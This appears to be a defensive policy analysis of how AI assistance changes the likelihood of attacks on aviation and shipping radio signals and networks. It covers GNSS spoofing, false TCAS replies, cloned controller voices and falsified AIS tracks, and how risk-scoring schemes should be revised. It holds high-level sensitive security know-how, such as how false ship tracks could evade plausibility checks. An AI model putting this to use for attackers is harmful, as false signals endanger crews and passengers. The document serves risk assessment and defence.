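AI can bring harder radio attacks, such as spoofing GNSS or deceiving TCAS, closer to that level. How much closer depends on which kinds of effort make the attack hard.

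| Component | What a radio attack needs | What AI does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An understanding of the signal and of why receivers accept it | Lowers it, though published research had already done much of this |
| Skill | The ability to make a false signal work outside a laboratory | Probably lowers it most |
| Working time | Design, building and testing | Lowers it, but much testing still has to happen on real equipment |
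| Equipment | A transmitter, and a means of checking what it sends | Leaves it; prices had already fallen |
| Physical presence | A place within radio range of the aircraft or ship | Leaves it |
| Exposure to discovery | A signal that others can hear, record and trace | Leaves it, apart from traces of the preparation |

Jamming takes almost no knowledge or skill, so AI makes little difference to it. Faking satellite signals, TCAS replies or landing guidance takes more of both. Skill was the missing component in attacks on TCAS until 2024, so these attacks are more worrying than jamming if AI can supply it.

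Evidence that AI can do radio work is recent. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, October 2026) tested six AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI on four ordinary tasks in building radio links, none of which involved aircraft, ships or satellite navigation. The models completed 54% of runs when they had the radio hardware but no special tools for it, and 79% when they also had measuring instruments, automatic checks and notes by human experts. On the hardest task, the share rose from 17% to 83%.

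Those percentages come from few runs. Each model tried each task once under each condition, so the change on the hardest task is the difference between one success in six and five in six. The hardware was attached in both conditions, and the researchers added the instruments, checks and notes together, so it is unclear which helped most. The result still fits what one would expect, since a model can write a program quickly but needs a way to check that the program produces the right radio signal. Setting that up takes equipment and some competence, which an inexperienced attacker may lack.

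AI makes radio attacks easier, because a person who could not have written the necessary software in a year may now have it in a week. In tests, AI models have broken into whole company networks on their own for a few hundred dollars or less, but no one has published an equivalent test for transport radio.

#### Presence

To reach an aircraft or a ship by radio, an attacker has to put a transmitter within range, and AI doesn't do that for them. Ships and low-flying aircraft are also much harder to reach from far away than aircraft at cruising altitude.

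An organised group with money can pay someone to be where an attack has to happen, and governments already pay people in this way for other purposes. In August 2023 Poland arrested two Russians for putting up recruitment posters for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, and investigators said Moscow had paid them. Someone who will put up posters for money might also leave a box on a roof. A recruit used to need training for such a job, and AI reduces that training, so the organiser can choose from more people who are already in the right place.

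Operators can also remove the need for an attacker to be near the runway by connecting ground transmitters to the internet, as the owners of some industrial controllers did with theirs. An intruder may then be able to control a transmitter through its computer. Keeping transmitters off public networks preserves the need to be nearby, a protection that AI cannot reduce.

#### The risk of being located

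A transmitter can be detected whenever it is switched on, however good the attacker's software is. Felux and colleagues estimated the position of the Kaliningrad spoofer from public data alone. Aircraft at similar heights are first affected at about the same distance from a spoofer, so their last correct positions lie roughly on a circle centred on the spoofer. Fitting a circle to 284 such positions from December 2024, when the spoofer affected more than 3,000 flights, gave a radius of about 220 kilometres and a centre inside Kaliningrad.

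This works for a transmitter that runs for weeks and affects many aircraft, but one that runs for ten minutes leaves far fewer data points. In cases with a known culprit, the time taken to find them has varied widely.

| Case | What the person did | Time before the authorities found the source |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey Turnpike, 2009 | Jammed GPS from a truck | About two years |
| Newark, 2012 | Jammed GPS from a pickup truck | One day after the FAA complained |
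| Melbourne, 2016 | Impersonated controllers and aircraft | Less than six months |
| Białystok, 2023 | Stopped trains | The same day |
| Wrocław, 2024–25 | Stopped trains | About 13 months |

The table leaves out everyone the authorities never found, so the typical risk is lower than it suggests. Catching the man in Wrocław took five specialised agencies as well as the police, and they succeeded because he kept coming back. Someone who attacks once and leaves takes a much smaller risk. According to AirlineGeeks' *‘Malicious’ Radio Transmissions Heard During Aircraft Emergency* (2025), a voice on the radio falsely told an aircraft at Cincinnati to "go around" in April 2025, and the FAA, which cannot detect every kind of radio threat in real time, said it would investigate only if there were another case.

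The risk of discovery will probably remain a strong deterrent for people who have jobs and families to lose and who understand that they are committing a crime, but it deters a government's agents much less.

### How many more attackers?

The components that AI leaves alone keep the number of radio attackers down, but they may not stop it from growing. Suppose that the number of attackers is

A = M × s × w

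where M is the number of people with a motive, s is the share of them with enough skill, and w is the share of the skilled who would get a transmitter, go within range and risk arrest. With invented figures, if 10,000 people have a motive, 1% have the skill and 1% of those are willing, there is one attacker. If AI raises the skilled share to 20%, there are 20. The unwillingness of the other 99% has prevented 1,980 more attackers, but the number has still risen twentyfold, and it would do so at any value of w.

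The formula assumes that newcomers are as willing to attack as the people who already had the skill. They could be less willing, because a longtime radio hobbyist owns the equipment and doesn't mind standing in a field with it, while someone who has asked an AI model for a program may lose interest when they have to buy hardware and travel. They could also be more willing if, as Schneier suggests, long training teaches restraint. Nobody has measured either effect for radio.

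The Polish trains give a rough idea of M × w, because the skilled share there was already close to 100%. In a country of about 37 million, the authorities have identified three culprits in the cases described here, over about 20 months, and an unknown number of others got away. This suggests that incidents in aviation and shipping would become more frequent but remain occasional. However, most people who would stop a train as a joke would be put off by a signal that can kill, while the same danger could attract a terrorist with no interest in an ordinary train stop. The Polish figures are therefore a poor guide to the rarest and most harmful attackers, who matter most.

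Radio attacks also don't scale the way attacks on computers do. A program that breaks into one company can try ten thousand others overnight, but a transmitter covers one area, and attacking a second area takes another transmitter and usually another person. Few attackers earn anything from the aircraft or ships they affect. A driver may be hiding his location from his boss, a prankster may enjoy the news coverage, and an army may be protecting its base. The argument that lower costs make thousands of neglected victims worth attacking therefore fits these cases badly.

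In shipping, crews that falsify their own ship's AIS reports are an important exception. They are on board with the transmitter, and transmitting alone draws no attention because they are legitimate senders. The remaining effort is mostly skill and working time, and the crew of a tanker carrying sanctioned oil has a clear financial reason to put it in. AI could help such a crew more than an outsider on shore, especially if it makes a false voyage more believable. Current detection methods mostly check for movements that no ship could make. A false track that stays within a real tanker's speed and turning limits would pass those checks, so analysts would have to compare it with radar or satellite images.

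Attacks on a single chosen target are the hardest to judge. Felux and colleagues describe how a strong military attacker could affect only one valuable aircraft and steer it slowly off course. They acknowledge that their method could not detect this, so the shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that such attacks aren't happening. Today such an attack probably requires an armed force. If AI supplied the skill, a smaller group might come closer to carrying one out, but it would still need suitable equipment in the right place and would have to get past airliners' checks against their inertial sensors.

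### Cloned voices on the radio

Voice imitation is the one part of a radio attack that AI has clearly made easy. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025, an audio engineer showed how easily software could copy air traffic controllers' voices. AIN's *DEF CON Talk Warns of ATC Voice Cloning ‘Nightmare’* (2025) describes an example in which a copied voice sends a waiting aircraft across a runway in front of landing traffic. This was a demonstration, and no aircraft received the instruction.

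A web search and a news search on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case of an AI-generated voice on air traffic radio. They could easily have missed one, and investigators may not have checked for one. At Cincinnati, for example, finding out whether the voice was synthetic would require an investigation.

In the Melbourne case, managers played recordings of the impostor to controllers so that they would know his voice. That would be useless against a clone of a colleague's voice. Other measures would work just as well against a machine. Controllers corrected false orders as soon as they heard them, warned crews in the recorded airport information, and prepared to confirm clearances with light signals from the tower. But these measures depend on the real controller hearing the false order or the crew reporting it, and on the first day in Melbourne the crew heard two false instructions that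 the controller did not.

The man in Melbourne managed his impersonation with his own voice, but a cloned voice gives the crew less reason to doubt an order in the few seconds they have. Crews can fairly safely obey a false order to break off a landing, but not one to cross an occupied runway. The danger from a more convincing voice therefore depends mostly on which instructions crews will accept without checking.

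### Networks need no transmitter

Airports, airlines, ports and ships also depend on computer networks, where AI affects attacks in almost the same way as in other industries. Network attacks don't face the limits that hold back radio attacks. An intruder doesn't need a transmitter or a position near the runway, and can work from another country, use the same program against many companies, and demand money to restore a check-in or cargo system.

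In ACI EUROPE's *Open Letter on the Emergence of “Mythos”-Class AI Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the airports' association warned suppliers about AI systems that can find, combine and exploit weaknesses without human help. The letter is dated 26 May, within weeks of the first published tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The association's director general, Olivier Jankovec, pointed out that an airport involves airlines, baggage and ground handlers, industrial systems, cloud services and software vendors, and that a weakness in any of them can disrupt operations "far beyond a single organisation".

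An airport's risk grows with the number of suppliers it depends on. If it depends on 50 companies and each has a 2% chance of a serious break-in during a year, the chance that at least one is broken into is about 64%. If AI doubles each company's risk to 4%, the combined chance rises to about 87%. These figures are invented and assume that the companies' risks are independent. They are not independent when several companies use the same software, because one flaw can then stop many of them at once.

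In its letter, ACI EUROPE asks suppliers to expose fewer systems to the internet, separate their networks, list the components in their software, disclose flaws quickly and plan for recovery. The letter cites no incidents or figures, and ACI EUROPE represents the suppliers' customers, who would like the suppliers to do more of the work. The advice is still ordinary good practice and matches what security agencies have been telling other industries.

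The letter does not mention satellite navigation, ADS-B or any other radio signal, and weaknesses in those signals do need a different response from flaws in networks. ACI EUROPE asks suppliers to run Mythos-class tools on their own products, including those already in use, to find hidden flaws before an attacker does. This can work for networks, because many of the flaws are unknown and the company that wrote the software can repair them. The radio weaknesses are already public, and no single supplier can repair them.

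Networks and radio signals are not completely separate, however. Controllers' screens show aircraft using data that computers combine from many ground stations, and an intruder in those computers could alter or remove the data without transmitting anything. Crews and pilots would still have their radios and their view outside, but comparing one ground station with another would not help if the intruder controlled the computers that combine their data. A ship with an internet connection raises the same concern on a smaller scale if its chart computers share a network with the ones the crew uses for email. In both cases the attacker does not need to be present, which removes the strongest protection that radio signals still have.

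## How should risks be ranked when effort no longer protects?

Transport authorities and companies cannot fix everything at once, so they rank risks, usually by combining how much harm an event would do with how likely it is. For ordinary breakdowns, engineers can estimate the likelihood from past failures. They have no comparable record of deliberate attacks, so they judge how difficult an attack is and treat difficult attacks as unlikely. When an attack gets easier, the ranking goes out of date even though the equipment hasn't changed.

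Suppose a port scores each risk from 1 to 5 for harm and for likelihood, then multiplies the two. A false radio command that could kill somebody gets 5 for harm but only 1 for likelihood, because a specialist needs several months to produce it. Its total of 5 ranks below the 8 for a recurring fault in the cargo database, which gets 2 for harm and 4 for likelihood. If a new tool lets a technician produce the command in two weeks, its likelihood score may need to rise to 3, which would bring the total to 15. The method still works, but somebody has to remember that the original likelihood score depended on specialists being rare.

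### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The most detailed public method for scoring effort belongs to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of products such as smartcards and network equipment. Evaluators give an attack points for five factors, and the sum is its attack potential. These are the main values in the Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluators' handbook:

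| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day or less, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month, 13 for up to four months, 19 for more than six |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient person 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built kinds 9 |

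A total of 0 to 9 counts as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high, and 25 or more as beyond high.

These factors cover the six components of effort fairly well. General know-how counts as expertise. "Knowledge of the product" means information that the maker keeps private, so a published signal format earns no points. Physical presence and the risk of discovery come under the window of opportunity, which is rated moderate when the attacker needs access for more than a day but less than a month.

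An invented example is a radio-controlled gate at a port, whose maker has published how its signal works. An expert needs four months to prepare an attack, must buy specialised equipment, and needs some days of access to the gate. The attack scores 13 for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge of the system, 4 for access and 4 for equipment. The total is 27, which is beyond high. AI then lets a proficient person do the same work in two weeks, which cuts the time score to 2 and the expertise score to 3. The total falls to 13, or enhanced-basic. The gate would previously have passed all five of the scheme's levels of vulnerability testing, but it now fails the three strictest.

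Access and equipment add 4 points each in both calculations, because a program cannot bring the attacker to the gate or supply a transmitter. The total would therefore not fall below 8 even if somebody with no training could finish the preparation in a day. This minimum offers little reassurance, since 8 is in the lowest band.

The floor also needs checking, because the Common Criteria count software as equipment. Having to write an extensive program can add the same 4 points to an attack's score as having to buy a measuring instrument. If the gate's 4 equipment points were for a program, AI could remove them too, and the score would fall to 9. The points for access would disappear if the owner connected the gate to the internet.

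A single total also hides how many points come from each factor. The three invented systems below all start at 27 points, and in each case AI reduces the work to two weeks for a proficient person. The points are listed in the same order as in the table of factors.

| Invented system | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Program that anyone can reach over the internet | 19 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 27 | 2 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
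| Radio-controlled gate | 13 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 27 | 2 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 13 |
| Guarded device that needs custom-built tools | 4 + 6 + 0 + 10 + 7 = 27 | 2 + 3 + 0 + 10 + 7 = 22 |

Anyone who had kept only the total scores would have ranked the three equally and could not have told which one to reassess. The method is fairly vulnerable to this problem because time and expertise account for up to 27 of the 57 possible points.

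The numbers are rough. According to the handbook, the values "are not mathematically proven" and evaluators may need to adjust them for a particular technology. If the proficient person needed three weeks instead of two, the gate would score 15 and move up a band, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful, though a fall from 27 to 13 is. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the methodology in May, and an evaluator starting now should check the values there. The method can account for AI as long as evaluators use up-to-date entries, because the handbook already allows for one kind of effort replacing another and for people giving away tools that need little expertise.

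Better tools cannot remove all the working time an attack needs. In the handbook's example, a terminal accepts about 60 guesses an hour at a code of at least four digits. With 5,026 possible four-digit codes, guessing the right one takes 42 hours on average, and a better program cannot make the terminal accept guesses faster. Radio attacks are similarly delayed when the attacker must wait for a particular ship or aircraft to come within range.

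Smartcard evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, because later attackers can skip the first part once a script is on the internet. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) still adds the two scores together, which makes sense for certifying a card before anyone has broken it. For ranking a weakness that researchers have already demonstrated, the effort of repeating the attack is the better guide. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, told attack specialists that the scaling of attacks is "catastrophic", since breaking one device matters far more if the method then works easily on others.

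### Attack complexity in CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which CISA used to score the two TCAS flaws, treats effort differently. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the analyst assumes that the attacker already knows the target well. Attack complexity is high only if the attacker has to get round a security measure or obtain a secret specific to the target. The attacker's skill, time and number of attempts do not count.

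A tool that only replaces skill should therefore leave the basic score unchanged. This is a strength of the system, because the score never depended on experts being rare. But many readers will take "high complexity" to mean that an attack is hard to learn. The definition has also changed. CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*, a reference page from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, documents an earlier version in which "high" meant that success depended on conditions beyond the attacker's control. A better tool can bring such a condition under control, so an old "high" rating may now be wrong even under the definition the analyst used.

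CVSS accounts for attacker effort through a separate group of threat metrics, which lower the score if nobody has exploited the flaw and no working exploit is public. FIRST recommends that equipment owners fill in these metrics but does not require it, and public databases usually give only the base score. The score is lowered because a flaw without a public exploit is thought to be harder to use. AI models can now write exploits from a description of the flaw, so the absence of a public one is less reassuring than it was.

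FIRST gives a flaw a higher basic score when an attacker can reach it over the internet than when the attacker has to be nearby, reasoning that more people could attack it remotely. CVSS version 4.0 also has an entry for whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, which is close to what AI changes. However, this entry does not alter the score, according to *CVSS V4.0* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

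The main limitation of CVSS is that it "is not a measure of risk," as NIST, the US standards agency, states in *Vulnerability Metrics*. FIRST leaves the equipment's owner to consider threats to life, legal requirements and the number of customers affected. An airline that ranked its weaknesses by CVSS alone would be using the scores for a purpose they weren't designed for.

### Security levels and airworthiness standards

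The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 62443 standards, which cover industrial controllers and the systems around them, grade protection by the kind of attacker it should stop. Owners divide a plant into zones, assess the risk in each and set a target level for it. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* gives the wording for each level. Level 1 is for casual or accidental violations. Level 2 is for deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 is for attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial systems. Level 4 is for attackers with greater resources and stronger motivation than those at level 3.

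These descriptions combine traits that used to occur together. People who knew industrial control systems had usually spent years learning them and had money or an employer's backing. AI can give much of that skill to someone with little money and only a passing interest, who fits neither level 2 nor level 3. An owner who chose level 2 because few attackers had industrial skills should reconsider, particularly after the American warning in August 2026 about attacks on Siemens controllers.

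Aircraft makers use a separate set of standards, which RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish as matching texts, DO-326A and ED-202A. Engineers start with the severity classes used in aviation safety, which run from no effect to catastrophic, and judge how well the aircraft's protections resist an attacker. The worse the outcome, the stronger the protection has to be. For random failures in airliners, the target is less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate such a rate for attackers, so engineers judge how difficult an attack would be instead. The standards' definition of an attack also excludes electromagnetic jamming, so a manufacturer can complete the security assessment without ranking the interference that aircraft meet most often.

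The method that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses to assess a whole industry also selects security levels based on attack potential. Each of these schemes in some way treats a harder attack as a smaller problem, which is reasonable if the attack stays hard for about as long as the equipment lasts.

### What moves up the list

A simple formula shows which weaknesses should move when attacks get easier. Let the expected harm before a repair be

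E = H × r × (1 − d) × T

where H is the harm that one successful attack does, r is the expected number of attacks a year that work technically, d is the chance that an independent check prevents the harm, and T is the number of years until the repair is complete. AI raises r, mostly where knowledge and skill were holding it down. The other three quantities determine how much the rise matters.

An invented example shows how AI could reverse the ranking of two weaknesses. The first would kill 100 people, nothing would catch it in time, and the repair takes ten years. The attack needs rare skill, so r is only 0.001 a year, and E is 100 × 0.001 × 1 × 10, or 1 death. The second would kill 20 people, a check would prevent half the accidents, and the repair takes two years. Many people already know how to carry out this attack, and the need to be on the spot limits them, so r is 0.1 a year. E is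 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 2, or 2 deaths, so the second weakness ranks first. If AI makes the skilled attack ten times as frequent and the other a fifth more frequent, the totals become 10 and 2.4, and the first weakness ranks higher.

A weakness therefore moves up most when it has all of these features:

- An attack could do severe harm.
- The weakness is already public, so an attacker does not have to discover it.
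- Knowledge, skill and working time were the main protection.
- No independent source of information would reveal the attack before the harm.
- The repair will take many years.

The effects multiply, so a tenfold rise in attacks adds little expected harm if the system's owner will replace it next month or if r was tiny to begin with. The same rise matters far less where a radar or a watchful officer catches nine attempts in ten. The list shows which ratings to review first, and some of them will turn out to be fine.

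AI barely changes the ranking of several kinds of attack. If an attacker needs rare equipment or has to stand next to the target, better software removes only part of the difficulty. Attacks that were already easy, such as jamming, cannot get much easier. Neither group should rank lower as a result. Jamming is by far the most common interference that aircraft meet, and it belongs near the top of an airline's list because it happens every day, regardless of AI.

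If replacing a weak system will take ten years, its rating should also account for attackers who may appear in year nine. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in the trade magazine POWER, called today's AI agents "the least-capable threats future infrastructure will ever face". His division sells industrial security, but the point holds for any equipment that outlasts several generations of AI models. Nobody can forecast what models will do in 2035, so a cautious owner can rate slow-to-repair equipment at its floor, counting only the points for access and physical equipment, and use the full current score for anything a patch can fix within weeks. Using the floor overstates the risk a little, because testing on real equipment will still take time.

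### Applying the criteria to radio signals and networks

The table applies the criteria to classes of system and shows the direction in which AI should move each one. It does not score any actual weakness.

| Class | What still holds an attacker back | Movement in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| False collision alerts (TCAS) | Transmitter, nearness, risk of discovery | Up, since skill was the main obstacle and checks usually come too late |
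| False landing guidance | The same | Up for approaches in low cloud; little in clear weather |
| False satellite positions | The same, with a longer range against high-flying aircraft | Up for small aircraft and ships that rely on GNSS alone; less for airliners with inertial sensors |
| Satellite jamming | Transmitter and place to use it | Little, but already high because it is frequent |
| False aircraft on ADS-B | Transmitter and nearness | Up where neither radar nor multilateration covers the area |
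| False voice instructions | Radio, nearness, risk of discovery | Little for orders that crews check; up for orders they carry out at once |
| False AIS reports from outside | Transmitter and nearness | Little for ships with a good lookout |
| False AIS reports by a ship's own crew | Almost nothing, as the transmitter is on board | Up for those who track ships from far away |
| Airport, port and airline networks | Defenders who notice, and any machine with no outside connection | Up most quickly, though owners can repair many flaws themselves |

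Attackers still have to be physically present to exploit most of the radio classes, so those should move up the ranking less than the networks. False collision alerts deserve more attention than the number of likely attackers alone would justify, because pilots have to obey the command before anyone can check it and because a repair needs worldwide agreement, so work on it has to start early. A network flaw that is more likely to cause trouble this winter may still be a smaller problem over ten years if its owner fixes it by spring.

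The same signal can rank differently for different operators. A false satellite position is a nuisance to an airliner whose inertial sensors reject it, but could be fatal to an air ambulance flying at night among mountains with little else to navigate by. A national ranking that gives each signal one score would average the two cases, and airliners would dominate because they fly more. Ranking signals separately for each type of user avoids this but makes the list longer.

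### Should consequence lead?

Some security specialists would rank rare, deliberate attacks by the severity of their outcomes and ignore likelihood. Steffenson's advice to design systems so that digital attacks can't cause catastrophic failures lends some support to this approach, since a mechanical relief valve protects a tank however likely an attack is.

There is a good case against estimating likelihood. If nobody has carried out a certain attack in 20 years, its annual chance may have been 0.1%, which would make 20 years without an attack almost certain. But even if the annual chance was 10%, there would be about a 12% chance of no attack in that time. The record cannot rule out either figure, and they differ by a factor of 100. The record also covers the period before AI, when fewer people could have attempted the attack.

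Attackers' motives are not enough to rank risks. The Common Criteria handbook concludes that it is difficult to derive a probability of attack from motivation except at the extremes. Attackers' tools are also hard to measure. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts in the United States, found that AI's cybersecurity abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure them, and that there is no widely accepted framework for doing so.

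Attackers also differ from breakdowns in a way that more data would not remove, because an attacker, unlike a worn pump, can choose to strike where engineers aren't looking. If a regulator leaves a weakness open because an attack seems unlikely, that decision may make the weakness more attractive to attackers.

Ranking by consequence alone, however, makes nearly everything urgent, because almost any signal that an aircraft uses could contribute to a crash if enough else went wrong. Suppose that an authority has 40 known weaknesses, 30 of which could in the worst case destroy an aircraft, and money to repair five a year. All 30 would rank equally at the top and take six years to repair, so something else would decide the order, perhaps how easy each repair is or how persistently someone asks for it. Smaller, more frequent harms would wait even longer. For example, interference that leads crews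 to switch off a terrain warning seldom kills anyone on the day, so it would rank below all 30 weaknesses, even though none of them has ever caused an accident.

Consequences are also hard to estimate. An analyst who follows every chain of events to its worst end will rate every risk as catastrophic. FIRST tells analysts to assume only a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker could achieve, which already requires judging what is likely.

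It is better to shortlist risks by consequence and then rank the shortlist by comparing what each attack requires, whether a second source of information exists, and how long a repair will take. An authority does not need to know whether the annual chance of an attack is 0.1% or 10% to see that one attack needs only a laptop and another needs a transmitter near a runway. These comparisons are still judgements about likelihood and can be wrong, but they depend much less on guesses about motive because they concern what any attacker would need. Where a repair is cheap and quick, such as installing an available software update, an owner can make it without ranking the risk first.

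This compromise works less well against governments. Whether an attack needs a laptop or a transmitter hardly matters to an armed force that already has transmitters, and its decision to attack is political. An operator flying near a conflict should therefore give more weight to consequences.

### When to look at a rating again

Many organisations review security ratings on a fixed cycle, and some ratings in transport are as old as the equipment. Irregular argues in *Offense at Scale* that most defences rest on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that there are too few experts to attack more than a small number of targets. Under that assumption, periodic review only has to catch a few serious attempts. Irregular sells the testing it recommends, but the history of attacks on small or obscure systems supports its argument fairly well.

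AI is improving too quickly for annual reviews of some risk ratings. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* describes a set of tests built from critical flaws in real software. The best AI agents at first exploited 13% of the flaws, and less than a year later OpenAI reported 90% for a new model. A rating based on the lower figure would have been badly wrong before its first annual review. Ratings that depend on the skill and time an attacker needs should probably be reviewed within six months. Those that depend on physical access can wait a few years, provided that the access does not change.

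A date is only a backstop, and some kinds of evidence should prompt a review at once.

| Evidence | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| An AI model does work, with little expert help, that the rating assumed only a specialist could do | Expertise and time |
| An open-weight model reaches the same level | Any credit given for AI developers' safeguards |
| Somebody publishes a working program or a reliable method | Score only the effort of repeating the attack |
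| Investigators trace an attack to people with little training | Expertise, and the assumed number of attackers |
| An owner connects equipment to a public network | Window of opportunity |
| An authority retires a radar or a ground beacon | The chance that a check catches the attack |
| A repair deadline slips | Years of exposure |

CERT-EU gives the example of FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical ability that was briefly the world's most active user of ransomware. The security firm Check Point found that AI had generated much of the group's software. This example involves office computers, so it is little evidence about radio attacks. Comparable evidence for aviation would be a published test in which a model, working with an inexperienced person, produced a convincing false signal in a shielded laboratory. Nobody has published such a test, so ratings of radio attacks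 have to rely for now on weaker evidence, such as how models perform on ordinary radio engineering.

Waiting for the first successful attack before acting is too late, even for software that its maker can patch quickly. Google's security analysts, cited by CERT-EU, estimate that attackers now start exploiting newly disclosed software flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists, compared with 63 days after disclosure in 2018.

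Evidence of these kinds should lead to a review rather than an automatic change of rating. Laboratories test models under different conditions, often without anyone defending the target, so a high score may be of little use in judging the risk to a ship's bridge. Reviews also cost money, and a small airline cannot reassess its fleet after each new AI model is released. Rating slow-to-repair equipment at its floor saves much of that work, because new models then don't affect the rating and the owner has to watch only for changes in access, equipment and independent checks.

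Whoever rates a risk has to record the reason, so that the next reviewer can test the rating. A reviewer could check "unlikely, because an expert would need four months" against the latest results in an afternoon, but would have no way to test "unlikely" alone.

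## What limits the harm until the signals are fixed?

Until an insecure signal is fixed, operators and governments can still reduce expected harm, E = H × r × (1 − d) × T, by raising d and holding down r. Fallback equipment and trained crews raise d, the chance that an independent check prevents the harm. Locating illegal transmitters and restricting access to strong AI models hold down r, the number of attacks a year. If the share of false signals that crews and controllers stop from doing harm rose from 50% to 90%, the share that does harm would fall from 50% to 10%, which would cancel out a fivefold rise in attacks.

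### Inertial navigation

Purely inertial systems are immune to jamming and spoofing, but they drift. Honeywell Aerospace, which makes such systems, puts typical drift at one to two miles an hour. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required airlines' systems to drift no more than two nautical miles an hour on 95% of flights of up to ten hours. At that limit, an aircraft that loses GPS for half an hour is one nautical mile off, which is tolerable in cruise. After five hours over an ocean, the error could reach ten nautical miles. The last stretch of a satellite-based approach typically requires accuracy of about 0.3 nautical miles, and drift could reach that in nine minutes. Inertial navigation can therefore guide an aircraft through an area of interference but not to a runway.

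Many aircraft have hybrid inertial units, which use GPS to keep correcting their drift, so false GPS signals can also corrupt the inertial position. OPSGROUP collected early reports of this from crews of Boeing and Embraer airliners and several business jets, mostly on one airway in Iraq near the Iranian border. The aircraft's inertial positions had gone wrong along with GPS, and the crews had to ask controllers where they were.

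Honeywell says its hybrid units stop using GPS when it diverges from what the inertial sensors predict. The company reports that in one test a unit rejected a false position that moved 60 nautical miles over an hour, but adds that performance may vary with the conditions. Boeing's Tim Murphy explains in *GNSS RFI* (2026) that engineers designed such cross-checks for signals that fail, and he describes their effectiveness against spoofing as "unquantified".

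### Ground beacons

The most useful beacon for an airliner is distance measuring equipment, or DME. The aircraft sends a pulse, the beacon replies, and the delay gives the distance. The distances to two beacons narrow the aircraft's location to two points, and its last known position usually shows which is right. Berz (2026), in *GNSS RFI Mitigation*, reports that more than 90% of commercial flights can navigate this way. The method keeps an aircraft within about one nautical mile of its route. European coverage is good in cruise and around most major airports.

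DME signals don't reach across oceans, and mountains block them at low altitude. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) describes some areas as vulnerable because they have few beacons of any kind. Smaller aircraft often lack the computer that calculates position from two DME distances, so they need the older VOR beacons, which give a bearing.

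Use of the beacons also depends partly on satellite signals. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the trade body for air traffic control providers, warns that jamming or spoofing can stop a flight computer from tuning beacons automatically, so pilots may have to tune them by hand. EASA and EUROCONTROL note that severe interference has also disrupted the special flights that check the beacons' accuracy. The beacons' signals don't prove who is transmitting them, and Murphy's diagram of an airliner labels the other radio receivers "independent but also potential attack surfaces".

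EU rules add to the problem. From 2030, they restrict the use of older procedures, including the most common kind of instrument landing approach, in favour of newer ones that mostly use satellites. Crews who rarely fly the older procedures lose practice in them. EASA now plans to amend the rules and is due to issue a formal opinion in 2027.

### Radar and controllers

A controller with radar can tell a lost crew which way to turn. CANSO published the 2024 reports from one control region beside a conflict zone. Controllers there filed 2,653 reports of jamming or spoofing, and in 513 of them, about 19%, the aircraft needed radar guidance. The other crews evidently managed with their onboard equipment, although the count probably leaves out many cases.

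Controllers also caught mistakes. In June 2024 an aircraft cruising at about 37,000 feet climbed without permission after a false terrain warning, while another was coming the other way 1,000 feet above. The controllers noticed the climb and told the crew about the traffic. The aircraft stopped climbing after about 400 feet. The two aircraft came closer than the rules allow but did not collide.

Interference with satellite signals can disrupt radar as well as an aircraft's GPS. In August 2024, every target on one of the region's radar screens jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two disappeared. Engineers concluded that interference had upset the satellite-set clocks of three of the five radars. They stopped using the radars' satellite antennas and set the clocks from another source, which has worked so far. Multilateration, the main check on false ADS-B reports,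 usually needs satellite time too, because it compares a signal's arrival times at several stations. An air traffic provider that counts it as an independent check should find out how its clocks are set.

Controllers can guide only so many aircraft by voice. If 30 aircraft in a sector lost GPS and one in five needed guidance, a controller would be steering six at once. Berz suggests using flight plans to estimate how many aircraft would need guidance, since the plans show whether an aircraft can use DME or inertial navigation or has only GPS. If too many have only GPS, the air traffic service provider can let fewer aircraft into the area. Even a controller's full attention may not be enough, as in the King Air crash in New Mexico.

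### What EASA asks for

EASA's bulletin of 3 July 2026, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, has the most complete list of what each party should do until the signals are fixed.

| Who | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Airlines and other operators | Train crews to recognise interference; plan routes and approaches that don't need satellites; allow fuel for longer approaches |
| Flight crews | Check position against beacons and satellite time against another clock; report problems in standard phrases |
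| Air traffic control providers | Keep beacons running; make sure surveillance survives interference; be ready to guide aircraft; review how much traffic each unit can handle |
| Manufacturers | Assess what happens when several systems fail together; explain how to detect spoofing and restore equipment |
| National authorities | Publish warnings; encourage coordination with the military before tests; keep unauthorised transmitters off the market |

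Airlines may normally fly with certain equipment out of order if something else can do its job. But EASA asks them not to enter an affected area if a backup for GNSS is broken, or if the substitute for a broken system relies on GNSS. It allows one flight to reach a place that can make the repair.

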